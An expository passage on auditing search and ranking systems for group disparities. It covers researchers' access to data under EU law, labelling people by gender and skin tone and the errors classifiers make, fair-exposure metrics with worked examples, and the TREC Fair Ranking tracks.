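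Another model used these labels to predict how often a user from one age group would be more satisfied than a user from another. A probability of 0.5 means no difference, and every prediction fell between 0.44 and 0.56, with older users predicted to be slightly more satisfied. Even this small difference may be partly an artefact of the method, which required no minimum gap for rewording. If young people simply reword queries more readily, the method would have counted that habit as dissatisfaction.

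Finally, the team applied the pairwise method to a leading competitor of Bing, using a week of searches from November 2011 that the analytics company comScore had collected from a consumer panel. These records had less detail, so clicks on the results page were the only measure. Older users again appeared to be slightly better served. The researchers concluded that the pattern probably came from unmeasured differences between age groups, because two independently developed engines were unlikely to share the same fault. That is plausible but not certain, since both engines could have learned from similar users or handled the same kinds of query poorly. The study gives fairly good evidence against a large gender gap in Bing's service to these users in 2016, but it is less conclusive on age and did not examine race, income or language.

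Outsiders can test for unequal service more easily when they know what a good page should contain. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* describes work by Scherr and colleagues, who checked whether Google displayed helpline information in response to suicide-related searches. The frequency varied greatly with language and location, and in some countries the feature seemed to be missing altogether. Auditors do not need to estimate user satisfaction to see that this puts some searchers at a disadvantage.

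### Who can get the data

Most researchers can't obtain logs like Bing's, and companies also restrict what outsiders can collect. Terms of service often forbid automated downloading, even of public pages. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues warned that scraping might violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and one of them had received legal advice that it almost certainly did. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the law, and in 2020 a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the Act. Companies can still block scripts and close accounts. Sites are now harder to scrape with simple tools, so auditors increasingly have to automate a full browser even when they aren't imitating a user.

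In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this data. Search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. But the companies write the risk assessments themselves, and the independent audits check compliance with the Act rather than measure disparities in search results.

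Google and Bing were the only conventional search engines under these rules in September 2026. The Commission had added ChatGPT on August 31 because of its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

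The right of access has so far been of little use to researchers. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave that September. One provision of the Act covers public data, but platforms disagree about what counts as public and run very different application procedures. Another covers non-public data, which could include logs. Applicants need an academic post, independence from commercial interests, strict data security and a project about systemic risk, and must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data a search engine holds, because companies' published catalogues are superficial. At the time of the talk, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

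Google's competitors will get more data under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to share anonymized search data with eligible rival engines and AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Licensing begins in January 2027, and licensees must pass external audits (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The data covers rankings, queries, clicks and views, but anonymization is likely to remove the information about individual searchers needed for a study like Bing's.

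## Assigning people in the results to groups

The finding that women made up 29.2% of the people in Google's pictures of lower chambers depended on software that labelled each person as a woman or a man. Most measurements of disparity involve a step like this, and labelling errors can make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is, or make one appear where none exists.

An auditor has to decide whether to record how people identify or how they look to others. Appearance usually matters more for a page of photographs, because searchers form their impressions from what they see. It can also matter more for discrimination, since a host who turns away a guest because she looks Black to him is acting on his perception. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) note in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* that Airbnb deliberately uses perceived traits to look for discrimination by hosts. But if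 the question is whether non-binary job candidates get fewer views, only the candidates can supply reliable labels.

Self-reports can also record mixed heritage, but many forms don't allow it. Ghosh and colleagues used gender data from the world chess federation, the international equestrian federation and the business database Crunchbase, all of which gave people only two genders to choose from. Auditors rarely have self-reports for people in search results, and legal or social barriers often stop employers and lenders from collecting them.

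### Human coders

For *Perceptions in Pixels* (2024), Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues paid 683 online workers to label people in image results from Google and Bing. For gender, the workers could choose feminine presenting, masculine presenting, non-binary presenting or unsure. They didn't have to label everyone as a woman or a man, but their labels still can't show how many non-binary people are on a page, because many non-binary people look like women or men to a stranger.

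Researchers usually report how far coders agree with a statistic called kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders agree on 90% of the people they label. If each labels half the people as women, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each labels only a tenth as women, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. Raw agreement therefore overstates the reliability of the coding on pages where most people belong to one group.

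The workers' agreement (kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.85 for gender and between 0.79 and 0.83 for age, but only between 0.44 and 0.52 for skin tone. Workers' own skin tone correlated weakly with the skin tone labels they chose (r = 0.21), so their disagreement was not random, and most of the workers were light-skinned. Even high agreement does not prove that labels are right, because coders who share a stereotype will make the same mistakes.

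Discarding disputed cases to clean the data may also remove a group from the audit. Ghosh and colleagues asked three workers to judge the race of each person in three datasets, and dropped the 2% to 6% of people for whom no label won a majority. People of mixed heritage are probably over-represented among those dropped.

### Racial categories and skin-tone scales

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) points out that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They also differ between labelling schemes. Ghosh and colleagues gave their coders one "Asian" option, which included the Indian subcontinent. FairFace, a widely used collection of labelled faces with a classifier of the same name, separates East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people. The same results page could look more or less diverse depending on which scheme the auditor picks.

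Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead, because people who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to sun. Three of its six types can describe people perceived as White, which leaves only coarse distinctions for most of the world. The Monk scale, which Google introduced in 2022, has ten levels and represents darker skin better.

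More levels are harder to apply consistently. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, prefer the Fitzpatrick scale partly for this reason, yet even there their three coders could rarely agree on whether someone was type III or IV, so they merged the two. Software can instead calculate an "individual typology angle" from the pixels:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

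Here L* is the lightness of the skin in the picture, and b* is where the skin's color falls between blue and yellow. The calculation is repeatable, but the result depends on the photograph as much as on the person. One dark-skinned person in the study had an unusually high angle, probably because the picture was bright.

No skin-tone scale can replace racial categories entirely, since a Japanese and a Swedish person may have the same tone. There is also little population data to compare the labels with. Gleason and colleagues had no reference distribution for the Monk scale, so they used its midpoint, 5.5, which may not be the average of any real population.

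### Names and pronouns

Names can help indicate a person's gender or race when a result has no photograph. Genderize, one of the tools that Ghosh and colleagues tested, infers gender from a database of about 114 million names from 242 countries and territories. Other tools infer race from the letters in a name or from patterns in email contacts, assuming that people tend to write to others like themselves. US lenders and health insurers combine surnames with addresses to infer race. When Ghosh and colleagues checked three race tools against voter records from North Carolina, the tools tended to misclassify members of minorities as White.

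A surname may come from a spouse or an adoptive parent, and it can reveal at most part of a mixed heritage. The gender a first name suggests can also vary by country. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States. Names work better for measuring how people react to them, as in a test that swaps Emily for Lakisha.

Pronouns in a biography can identify someone who uses "they", which a tool with two gender categories will miss. But many results have no biography, and languages such as Finnish and Turkish use one word for "he" and "she". It helps to combine clues, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they labelled the gender of members of parliament from their names, titles and photographs.

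### Face analysis since *Gender Shades*

Those labels were the answer key for a test of commercial software. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran official photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They grouped Fitzpatrick types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The error rates were:

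| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates, between 6.3% and 12.1%, hid these differences. The European photographs tended to be sharper, so the pair also looked at the South African photographs alone, which were consistent in quality and showed a wide range of skin tones. They found much the same pattern.

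Skin tone may not have been the direct cause of the gap in accuracy. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) changed the skin tone in photographs and cropped out the hair, and concluded that neither skin type nor hair length drove the gap. But lip and eye makeup were strong cues for "female". If that is generally true, software may undercount women engineers more than women models with the same skin tone, because the models probably wear more makeup in photographs.

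All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This contrast suggests that companies fixed what outsiders had measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found a similar contrast between Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, and Microsoft and Amazon, which had. Because of these changes, *Gender Shades* is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's software.

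Recent tests show that the accuracy of gender classification still depends on the tool and the picture. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, using 26,400 faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On faces generated without a descriptive adjective, FairFace classified at least 95.5% of women correctly in each racial group. DeepFace, another common tool, classified nearly all men correctly, but only 51.1% of women from the older generator and 76.5% from the newer one. For women generated as "unhappy", its accuracy was about 10%. The study treated the gender in the prompt as the truth, so some of these errors may have occurred because the generator produced faces that most people would take for men's. It also left out mixed-race and non-binary people.

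Other groups can be at a disadvantage too. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), two commercial tools each correctly identified the gender of only 85% of men with Down syndrome.

General-purpose models that can describe pictures still have this problem. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several on 2,000 FairFace photographs and found that some almost never labelled certain subgroups correctly. A label counted as correct if it matched FairFace's own label, which is a judgement of appearance. How tightly the faces were cropped affected some types of model more than others. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labelled a huge collection of web images, relied on agreement between several models, which removes mistakes peculiar to one model but keeps any that the models share.

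### How errors distort a count

Suppose a classifier recognizes 80% of women as women, its true positive rate, and misreads 3% of men as women, its false positive rate. On a page where 30% of the people are women, it will report

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.261

or 26.1%. An auditor who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

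In this case, (0.261 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) gives 30% again. The same classifier would overstate a very small share. If 5% of the people were women, it would report 6.9%, because there would be so many men to misclassify as women.

Comparisons between pages are safer if the error rates are the same on each page. The classifier above would then show 77% of any real difference between two pages, so it would understate the gap but not reverse it.

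The correction fails when the error rates were measured on different kinds of people or pictures from those in the results. In 2017, Face++ correctly classified 78.7% of all women in the test and misclassified 0.7% of men as women. Suppose two pages of results are each 30% women, but one shows only lighter-skinned people and the other only darker-skinned people. Face++ would classify 28.8% of the people on the first page as women and 20.1% on the second. Correcting both figures with the overall error rates gives 36.0% and 24.9%, which moves the first page's estimate further from the true 30% and widens the false gap between the pages.

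Using separate error rates for each skin tone would fix this example, but it would not account for differences in makeup, expression or image style. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the audit's own images and estimate the error rates from those labels, although human labels also have limits.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, shows why the sample of labels checked by hand needs to be large enough. The audit used DeepFace to label 8,100 images, and DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men. The paper argues that only an implausibly large error could produce that figure from an even split. But with the accuracy that Doh and colleagues measured on the older version of Stable Diffusion, DeepFace would classify 74% of the people in an evenly split set as men. The audit's manual check, in which one of its authors agreed with 48 of 50 labels, is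 a better defence of the figure. But if the figure is right, a sample of 50 would contain only about a dozen women, too few to estimate how often DeepFace labels women as men.

Lafargue and colleagues build classifier error into the statistical test. For example, to check for an even gender split with a classifier that is 95% accurate, they replace a random 5% of its labels with coin flips, run the test, repeat this many times and take the median p-value. Of 135 combined tests for parity with a target distribution, 20 found no significant disparity with this adjustment, compared with six without it. The adjustment reduces false alarms, but the method can miss real disparities, which the team accepts in order to get auditors to use it.

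### Labelling only a sample

Careful labels are expensive, so an auditor may be able to afford them for only some of the results. Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, choose results at random but give higher-ranked ones a better chance of selection. They then weight each labelled result by the inverse of that chance. A result with a one-in-two chance of selection counts as two results, and one with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. The estimated share of a group in the first k results is

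(1/k) × Σ (1/θᵢ)

where the sum covers the labelled results that belong to the group, and θᵢ is the chance that result i would enter the sample.

The team tested this on 800 simulated search systems with labels for 10% of the results. The typical error in a group's exposure was 0.034, compared with 0.042 when every position was sampled equally and 0.141 when unlabelled results were deleted and the gaps closed. For a plain count of group shares, equal sampling worked about as well as the weighted version. The method assumes two groups and correct labels, so it can't correct for a large number of bad labels, but it suits an auditor who can label a small number of people accurately.

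### When a ranking relies on inferred labels

Wrong labels do more harm when a system acts on them. Ghosh and colleagues tested an algorithm from LinkedIn that reorders candidates so that the list down to any point includes roughly each group's share of the pool. If Hispanic men are 10% of the pool, at least one should appear in the first ten places and at least two in the first twenty.

In simulations, the rankings generally became less fair as label accuracy fell. The team then re-ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 start-up founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes, using labels from name-based tools or DeepFace. They judged the results against self-reported gender and the race human coders perceived.

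For the chess players, every set of inferred labels produced a much less fair ranking than the reference labels, and one set was worse than no re-ranking. One name tool had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic. These men took places that the algorithm had reserved for Hispanic men, leaving Hispanic men with less representation than in the original list. Some high-scoring men were also mislabelled as women, so the algorithm did less to move women up. The equestrian rankings were closer to the fair result on average, but most of the tools still left Asian men under-represented.

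Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels for fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate. They tested only one algorithm, some of the groups were so small that a few errors could change the outcome, and newer tools may infer labels more accurately. Even so, an algorithm that reserves places by label will give them to the wrong people whenever the labels are wrong. Standard measures of ranking quality barely changed in the study, so a company that monitored only those measures would not have noticed the harm.

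### Judging texts instead of people

A page of text can favour one gender even if it lists no people to assign to groups. Older measures count words such as "he" and "she", but these counts can mislead. A passage about a boy whose mother struggles to manage his hair contains both male and female words, so a word count may treat it as neutral.

In *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025), Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues asked language models to classify passages as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. On an existing dataset built around gender stereotypes, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) reached a kappa of 0.86 with human labels, compared with 0.27 for word counts. The paper calls this a 58.77% improvement, but it is a difference of 0.59 in kappa.

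The team also collected new labels for 893 passages from ordinary search results. The best model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for word counts. It was right 82% of the time, but a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right 71% of the time. The human coders' kappa was also only 0.57, which suggests that people do not share a clear idea of what counts as bias here.

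The labels may also reflect who a passage is about rather than bias. The paper counts the passage about the boy's hair as biased towards men, although it may simply be about a boy. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. The same Llama model scored 0.57 with one example in its instructions, 0.22 with none and 0.28 with three. Some models were better at detecting bias towards one gender than the other. Mixtral, an open-weight model, correctly labelled 76% of passages with male stereotypes but 63% of those with female ones, so its errors alone could make a balanced set of results look skewed towards men.

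## Measuring a group's exposure in a ranking

Once the people on a results page have group labels, an auditor can compare how much exposure each group gets. This requires weighting each position by how much attention it is likely to receive.

### A page of ten candidates

Suppose a recruiter's search returns ten candidates, with women at positions 4, 6, 8 and 10. The auditor first chooses a weight for each position. A common choice is

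weight of position j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Another choice halves the weight at each step down the page.

| Position | Candidate | Logarithmic weight | Halving weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | man | 0.63 | 0.500 |
| 3 | man | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 4 | woman | 0.43 | 0.125 |
| 5 | man | 0.39 | 0.063 |
| 6 | woman | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 7 | man | 0.33 | 0.016 |
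| 8 | woman | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| 9 | man | 0.30 | 0.004 |
| 10 | woman | 0.29 | 0.002 |

A candidate's exposure is the weight of her position, averaged over searches if the order changes between them. With logarithmic weights, a candidate who comes first in half of the searches and third in the other half has an exposure of 0.75.

The auditor then averages exposure within each group. With logarithmic weights, the four women average 0.35 and the six men 0.53. The auditor can report the difference, −0.18, or the ratio, 0.66. Women hold 40% of the places but get 30.6% of the total exposure. With halving weights, they get 8.3%, and their average is 0.14 times the men's.

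The men may also have higher relevance scores. If the women average 0.7 and the men 0.8, dividing each group's exposure by its relevance gives

(0.348 / 0.7) / (0.525 / 0.8) = 0.76

The scores account for part of the gap, but women still get 24% less exposure than men for the same amount of relevance.

### How people look at the page

The difference between 30.6% and 8.3% comes entirely from an assumption about how quickly searchers' attention falls with rank. Logarithmic weights come from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of ranking quality. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) used halving weights in some experiments and wrote that these weights closely follow earlier observations of position bias. If so, logarithmic weights probably understate disparities in web search.

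The right weights depend on the service. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, point out that people see more items when scrolling through a social media feed than when checking the results of one web search. In their simulated audits, the same ranking could appear biased for or against a group, depending on how attention fell with position.

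If the women in the example are instead at positions 2 to 5, they get 42.9% of the exposure with logarithmic weights, slightly more than their share of places. But if searchers look only at the first result, the women get none. Biega and colleagues included that extreme case because services such as Uber show only the best match by default.

*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites research showing that visually unusual items draw more attention than their positions predict. A candidate in sixth place with a striking photograph may therefore get more views than the one in fifth. The paper treats the exposure of rankings that contain such items as unknown.

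A company can estimate its weights from click records or by experimenting with the order of results. Outside auditors usually can't, so they should report the disparity under several plausible sets of weights. If the disparity changes direction from one set to another, the result reflects the choice of weights more than the search system.

### Exposure relative to relevance

The ratios in the worked example follow Singh and Joachims (2018). *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* describes six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Each score is the share of employers who would find that applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts all the men first. The groups' average relevance differs by only 0.03, but with logarithmic weights the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The paper describes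 this as 30% less exposure for women, which is roughly the absolute gap between the averages, but the women's average is 45% lower relative to the men's.

Singh and Joachims define three standards. Demographic parity requires equal average exposure for each group, whatever its relevance. It needs no relevance scores, but both useful and useless rankings can satisfy it. If the three women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, mixing them evenly with the men would still satisfy parity, even though about every second applicant would be irrelevant to employers.

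The second standard requires exposure in proportion to average relevance. Its measure, the disparate treatment ratio, is the one that gave 0.76 for the page of ten. The third concerns clicks, which the paper estimates by multiplying each result's exposure by its relevance:

disparate impact ratio = (women's average clicks / women's average relevance) / (men's average clicks / men's average relevance)

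If every woman on the page scores 0.7 and every man 0.8, this ratio is 0.66, the same as for plain exposure. Relevance appears in both the clicks and the divisor, so it cancels out. Two measures that both account for relevance can therefore give different answers for the same page.

The names of the two ratios are also misleading, because neither ratio can show disparate treatment in the legal sense. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, renamed them the exposed utility ratio and the realized utility ratio to avoid this confusion.

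Sometimes no order of the results satisfies the second standard. On the page of ten, women's average exposure is 0.56 times men's if all the women come last and 1.94 times men's if they all come first. Exposure can be proportional to relevance only if the ratio of women's average relevance to men's lies between those limits. If that ratio were 0.4, women would get more than a proportional share of exposure even in the bottom four places. Adding results from neither group widens the limits, so those results also affect whether a page can meet the standard.

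Group averages also don't show how exposure is divided within a group. If the strongest woman on the page swapped places with the weakest, the disparate treatment ratio would stay the same, although the strongest would have lost much of her chance of an interview. Singh and Joachims note that the measure can be applied with each person as a separate group, which makes it similar to the approach of Biega and colleagues.

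### Sharing attention over many searches

Because only one candidate can come first, Biega and colleagues judge a series of rankings instead of a single page. They add up the attention each person receives (A) and the attention her relevance entitles her to (R), both scaled so that they total 1 in each search:

unfairness = Σ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

Suppose two lawyers are equally relevant and searchers look only at the first result. After one search, one lawyer has received 1 unit of attention and the other 0, while each was due 0.5, so unfairness is 1. It falls to 0 if they swap places for the next search, but rises by 1 with each search if they stay in the same order.

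The team tested this on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as relevance. Ratings were similar across listings, but if attention halves with each place down the top five, the first listing gets just over half of it. When searchers were assumed to look only at the top listing, repeating the same order made unfairness grow steadily. When listings could be reordered freely, unfairness fell close to zero each time the number of searches reached a multiple of the number of listings. Geneva had 1,728 listings, so an audit covering only a few hundred searches might find unfairness that later searches would correct. Evening out attention took longer still on data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where each author appeared in relatively few rankings.

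This measure has other drawbacks for an audit of discrimination. A value of zero means that every group received the attention it was due, but a value above zero doesn't show which group received too little. The measure also uses the system's own relevance scores, so it tests whether the system allocates attention in line with those scores, not whether the scores are right.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) object to adding up attention across different queries. A tax lawyer ranked too low in searches for tax advice could make up the missing attention in searches for divorce lawyers, which would help neither her nor the searchers. They instead compare results for the same query, on the principle that equally relevant items should have the same expected exposure.

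They define a target by imagining an ideal system that always puts more relevant results above less relevant ones and shuffles those with equal relevance. The measure is the squared distance between each result's expected exposure (ε) and its exposure under that ideal system (ε*):

loss = Σ (εᵢ − εᵢ*)²

If each place in the ranking gets half the weight of the one above it, two equally relevant lawyers in the top two places should each get an exposure of 0.75. A fixed order gives them 1 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.125. Alternating the order reduces the loss to zero. Any fixed order of equally relevant results has a loss above zero, however good the ranking is otherwise.

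The loss has one part that measures how unevenly the system spreads exposure and another that measures how much exposure goes to relevant results. The first part alone is a poor guide because a random shuffle of all the results scores best on it. For groups, the auditor adds up the exposure of each group's results and compares the totals with a target, which can be equal exposure, population shares or shares of relevance. The method works for any number of groups, but squaring the differences hides whether a group got too much or too little exposure. If an under-represented group tends to receive lower relevance grades, the standard target also gives it less exposure, and Diaz and colleagues suggest using a different target in such cases.

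### Cut-offs, distances and pairs

Yang and Stoyanovich proposed an older family of measures that compares a group's share of the first k results with its share of the whole list. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* gives an example in which a university interviews its top four applicants in order. Half of all applicants are women, but only one woman is in the top four. Swapping the fourth applicant for the next woman makes the top four half women, but the first two interviews still go to men. Comparing the shares at several cut-offs, rather than only at four, reveals this imbalance.

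The basic measure in the family is

unfairness = (1/Z) × Σ |group's share of top k − group's share of list| / log₂(1 + k)

where the sum covers the chosen cut-offs and Z is the largest value the sum could take for that list. Other versions compare ratios or whole distributions. The cut-offs matter a great deal. If they are 10, 20, 30 and so on, a page of ten has only one cut-off, where women's share is 40% by definition, so the measure can't detect any disparity. With cut-offs after every second result, the example page scores 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

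A related test, FAIR, checks whether a group's share at any cut-off is lower than chance would explain. If each place independently had a 40% chance of going to a woman, the first three places would all go to men 22% of the time. The example page passes the test at the 5% level. To fail, it would need men in all of the first six places, which would happen by chance 4.7% of the time. One page of ten results is therefore weak evidence of a biased system, whatever its exposure ratio.

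Sapiezynski and colleagues compare a group's share of exposure with a target share:

unfairness = distance(exposure shares, target shares)

This measure requires the auditor to choose explicit weights, a target and a way of measuring distance. With logarithmic weights, the example page is 9.4 percentage points below a 40% target and 19.4 points below a 50% target.

Pairwise measures compare people two at a time and ignore weights. The example page has 24 pairs of one woman and one man. The woman ranks higher in six and the man in 18, so the score is (6 − 18)/24 = −0.5, where 0 is parity. Another version uses only pairs in which the two people differ in relevance. It compares how often a more relevant woman ranks above a less relevant man with how often a more relevant man ranks above a less relevant woman. This version can detect a system that recognizes merit less reliably in one group,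 but it needs good relevance scores.

Unless a measure weights positions, swapping third and fourth place counts as much as swapping ninth and tenth. Some pairwise measures also require the full ranking or the system's scores, which a company might not disclose.

The measures react differently when the same four women move to the bottom or top of the page:

| Measure (value at parity) | Women at 4, 6, 8, 10 | Women last | Women first |
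|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio (1) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Shares at every second cut-off (0) | 0.46 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Distance from a 40% share of exposure (0) | 9.4 points | 12.7 points | 16.4 points |
| Pairwise difference (0) | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The cut-off and distance measures both rate the page with women first as less fair than the page with women last. Neither measure shows which group is ahead, so an auditor who reports only the score could mislead readers about who lost out.

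### Small groups and missing data

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, tested 11 measures against 13 properties that a user might expect of them. The distance measure and the three cut-off measures each met only one, that their values stay within fixed limits. The exposure measures met more of them, but only the pairwise measure had extreme values that stayed consistent across list lengths and group sizes.

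The distance therefore understates how badly a ranking treats small groups. If the page of ten has one woman and she comes last, she gets 6.4% of the exposure with 10% of the places. The distance is only 3.6 points, compared with 12.7 when four women come last, although in both cases the women are ranked as low as possible. Schumacher and colleagues found this flaw in most of the measures they tested, and they advise caution in using them for minorities that already experience discrimination. Long lists have a similar effect. Logarithmic weights change little between positions 200 and 300, so even a list that puts one whole group last can have an exposure ratio fairly close to 1.

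A ratio can also become extremely large when a page has very few results from the comparison group, and it is undefined when the page has none. If an auditor averages ratios over thousands of queries, a few such pages may determine the result. Adding up each group's exposure over all the queries before dividing makes this less likely.

Raj and Ekstrand ran into several of these problems when they applied the measures to academic search systems from a public competition and to four book recommendation algorithms tested on 5,000 users of the reading site Goodreads. They had to leave out the cut-off family because it broke down too often when group labels were missing. For example, a list with fewer than ten labelled people counted as perfectly fair.

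The remaining measures often ranked the systems differently, and pairs that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. Expected exposure loss and the distance from equal exposure agreed most consistently. Some comparisons included only four or five systems, so a few changes of order could greatly alter the agreement. Raj and Ekstrand could not tell which design choices caused the disagreements. The measures also have different goals, and a system that gives groups equal exposure can still match exposure poorly to relevance.

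For single rankings, they recommend the distance measure of Sapiezynski and colleagues, partly because it can handle several groups and people who belong to more than one. For example, a candidate of mixed heritage could count half towards each of two groups, and an uncertain label could count in proportion to its probability. For repeated searches, they recommend the measures of Diaz and colleagues.

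Missing relevance judgements are harder to handle. The usual shortcut is to treat unjudged results as irrelevant. On the page of ten, suppose assessors have judged all of the men but only half of the women, and the judged women average 0.7. Counting the unjudged women as zero halves the women's average to 0.35 and raises the disparate treatment ratio from 0.76 to 1.51. Women then appear to get too much exposure only because nobody has assessed half of them. Using the system's own scores, as Biega and colleagues do, avoids the gaps but gives up an independent check on relevance.

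### The TREC Fair Ranking tracks

Researchers needed a shared test in which different systems rank the same material. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, introduced one in 2019. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes how participants reordered papers for queries from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, aiming to give relevant authors from different groups fair exposure. Participants did not know which groups the organizers would use, so they could not tune their systems to those groups.

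The organizers released 635 evaluation queries and built five sequences of 25,000 searches from them. The same query could appear many times, and a system could return a different ranking each time. They assumed that a relevant paper satisfied a searcher 70% of the time, ending the search, and that an unsatisfied searcher went on to the next result half of the time. If the first paper is relevant, the second therefore gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the first one's exposure. If the first is irrelevant, the second gets 0.5. A paper's exposure depends on the relevance of the papers above it as well as on its position.

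For each group, the organizers subtracted its share of relevance (R) from its share of exposure (E) and combined the differences:

unfairness = √Σ (E − R)²

If one of two groups supplies 20% of the relevance but gets 12% of the exposure, each group's share of exposure differs from its share of relevance by 8 points, and unfairness is 0.11. The order of the participants' systems changed when the organizers switched from grouping authors by the economic development of their countries to grouping them by the h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite their work. A random shuffle was among the fairer entries but gave searchers the worst results.

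The test had serious gaps. Assessors labelled only 2,866 of 5,620 papers, and the organizers did not know whether papers from some groups were more likely to lack labels. Participants reordered small sets of papers chosen by Semantic Scholar, so they could not recover relevant papers that it had ranked too low to include. The organizers did not use gender because publishing gender labels for real people raised ethical and privacy problems. They also counted a paper as relevant if anyone had clicked on it for that query, so the relevance labels may have reflected searchers' preference for well-known authors, which the test was partly meant to counteract.

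Later tracks changed the material and the measure, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. The 2020 track added a task in which systems searched for papers instead of only reordering a given set. In 2021, systems ranked Wikipedia articles, and the group labels included geography. The 2022 track used a version of the attention-weighted distance. None of the scores measures how fair a commercial search engine is.

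### How biased relevance scores hide a disparity

Suppose the women and men on the page of ten are equally good, and each group deserves an average score of 0.8. The women's true disparate treatment ratio is then 0.66. If the system underrates the women, giving them an average of 0.7, the measured ratio rises to 0.76. At an average of 0.53, the ratio reaches 1 and the page appears perfectly fair. The candidates are in the same order in all three cases, so a system can get a better ratio just by underrating women.

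The bias may come from searchers. Singh and Joachims point out that the men's small advantage in their job example could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women, a problem they leave aside. Proportional exposure would still leave women at a disadvantage because of that prejudice, but it would stop the ranking from magnifying it.

In Balagopalan and colleagues' click simulation, using inferred instead of true relevance changed the exposure ratio by 0.03 or less in three datasets. When they varied the relative sizes of the groups, the error in one dataset ranged from about −0.10 to 0.12, and at some group sizes the system looked fairer than it was. These errors are small, but the simulated searchers clicked based on position and relevance, not group. Searchers who avoid one group's results could distort the scores much more.

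Even an unbiased score can mislead if its scale is arbitrary. Schumacher and colleagues added the same constant to every relevance score for five queries from the 2021 TREC track. For two of the queries, this reversed which group the measures showed as having an advantage. The same can happen with the page of ten. If its lowest score is 0.6, a common rescaling method first subtracts 0.6 from every score. The group averages become 0.1 for women and 0.2 for men, and the disparate treatment ratio rises from 0.76 to 1.32, even though the ranking is the same. Exposure in proportion to relevance makes sense only if a score of 0.8 means twice as much merit as 0.4.

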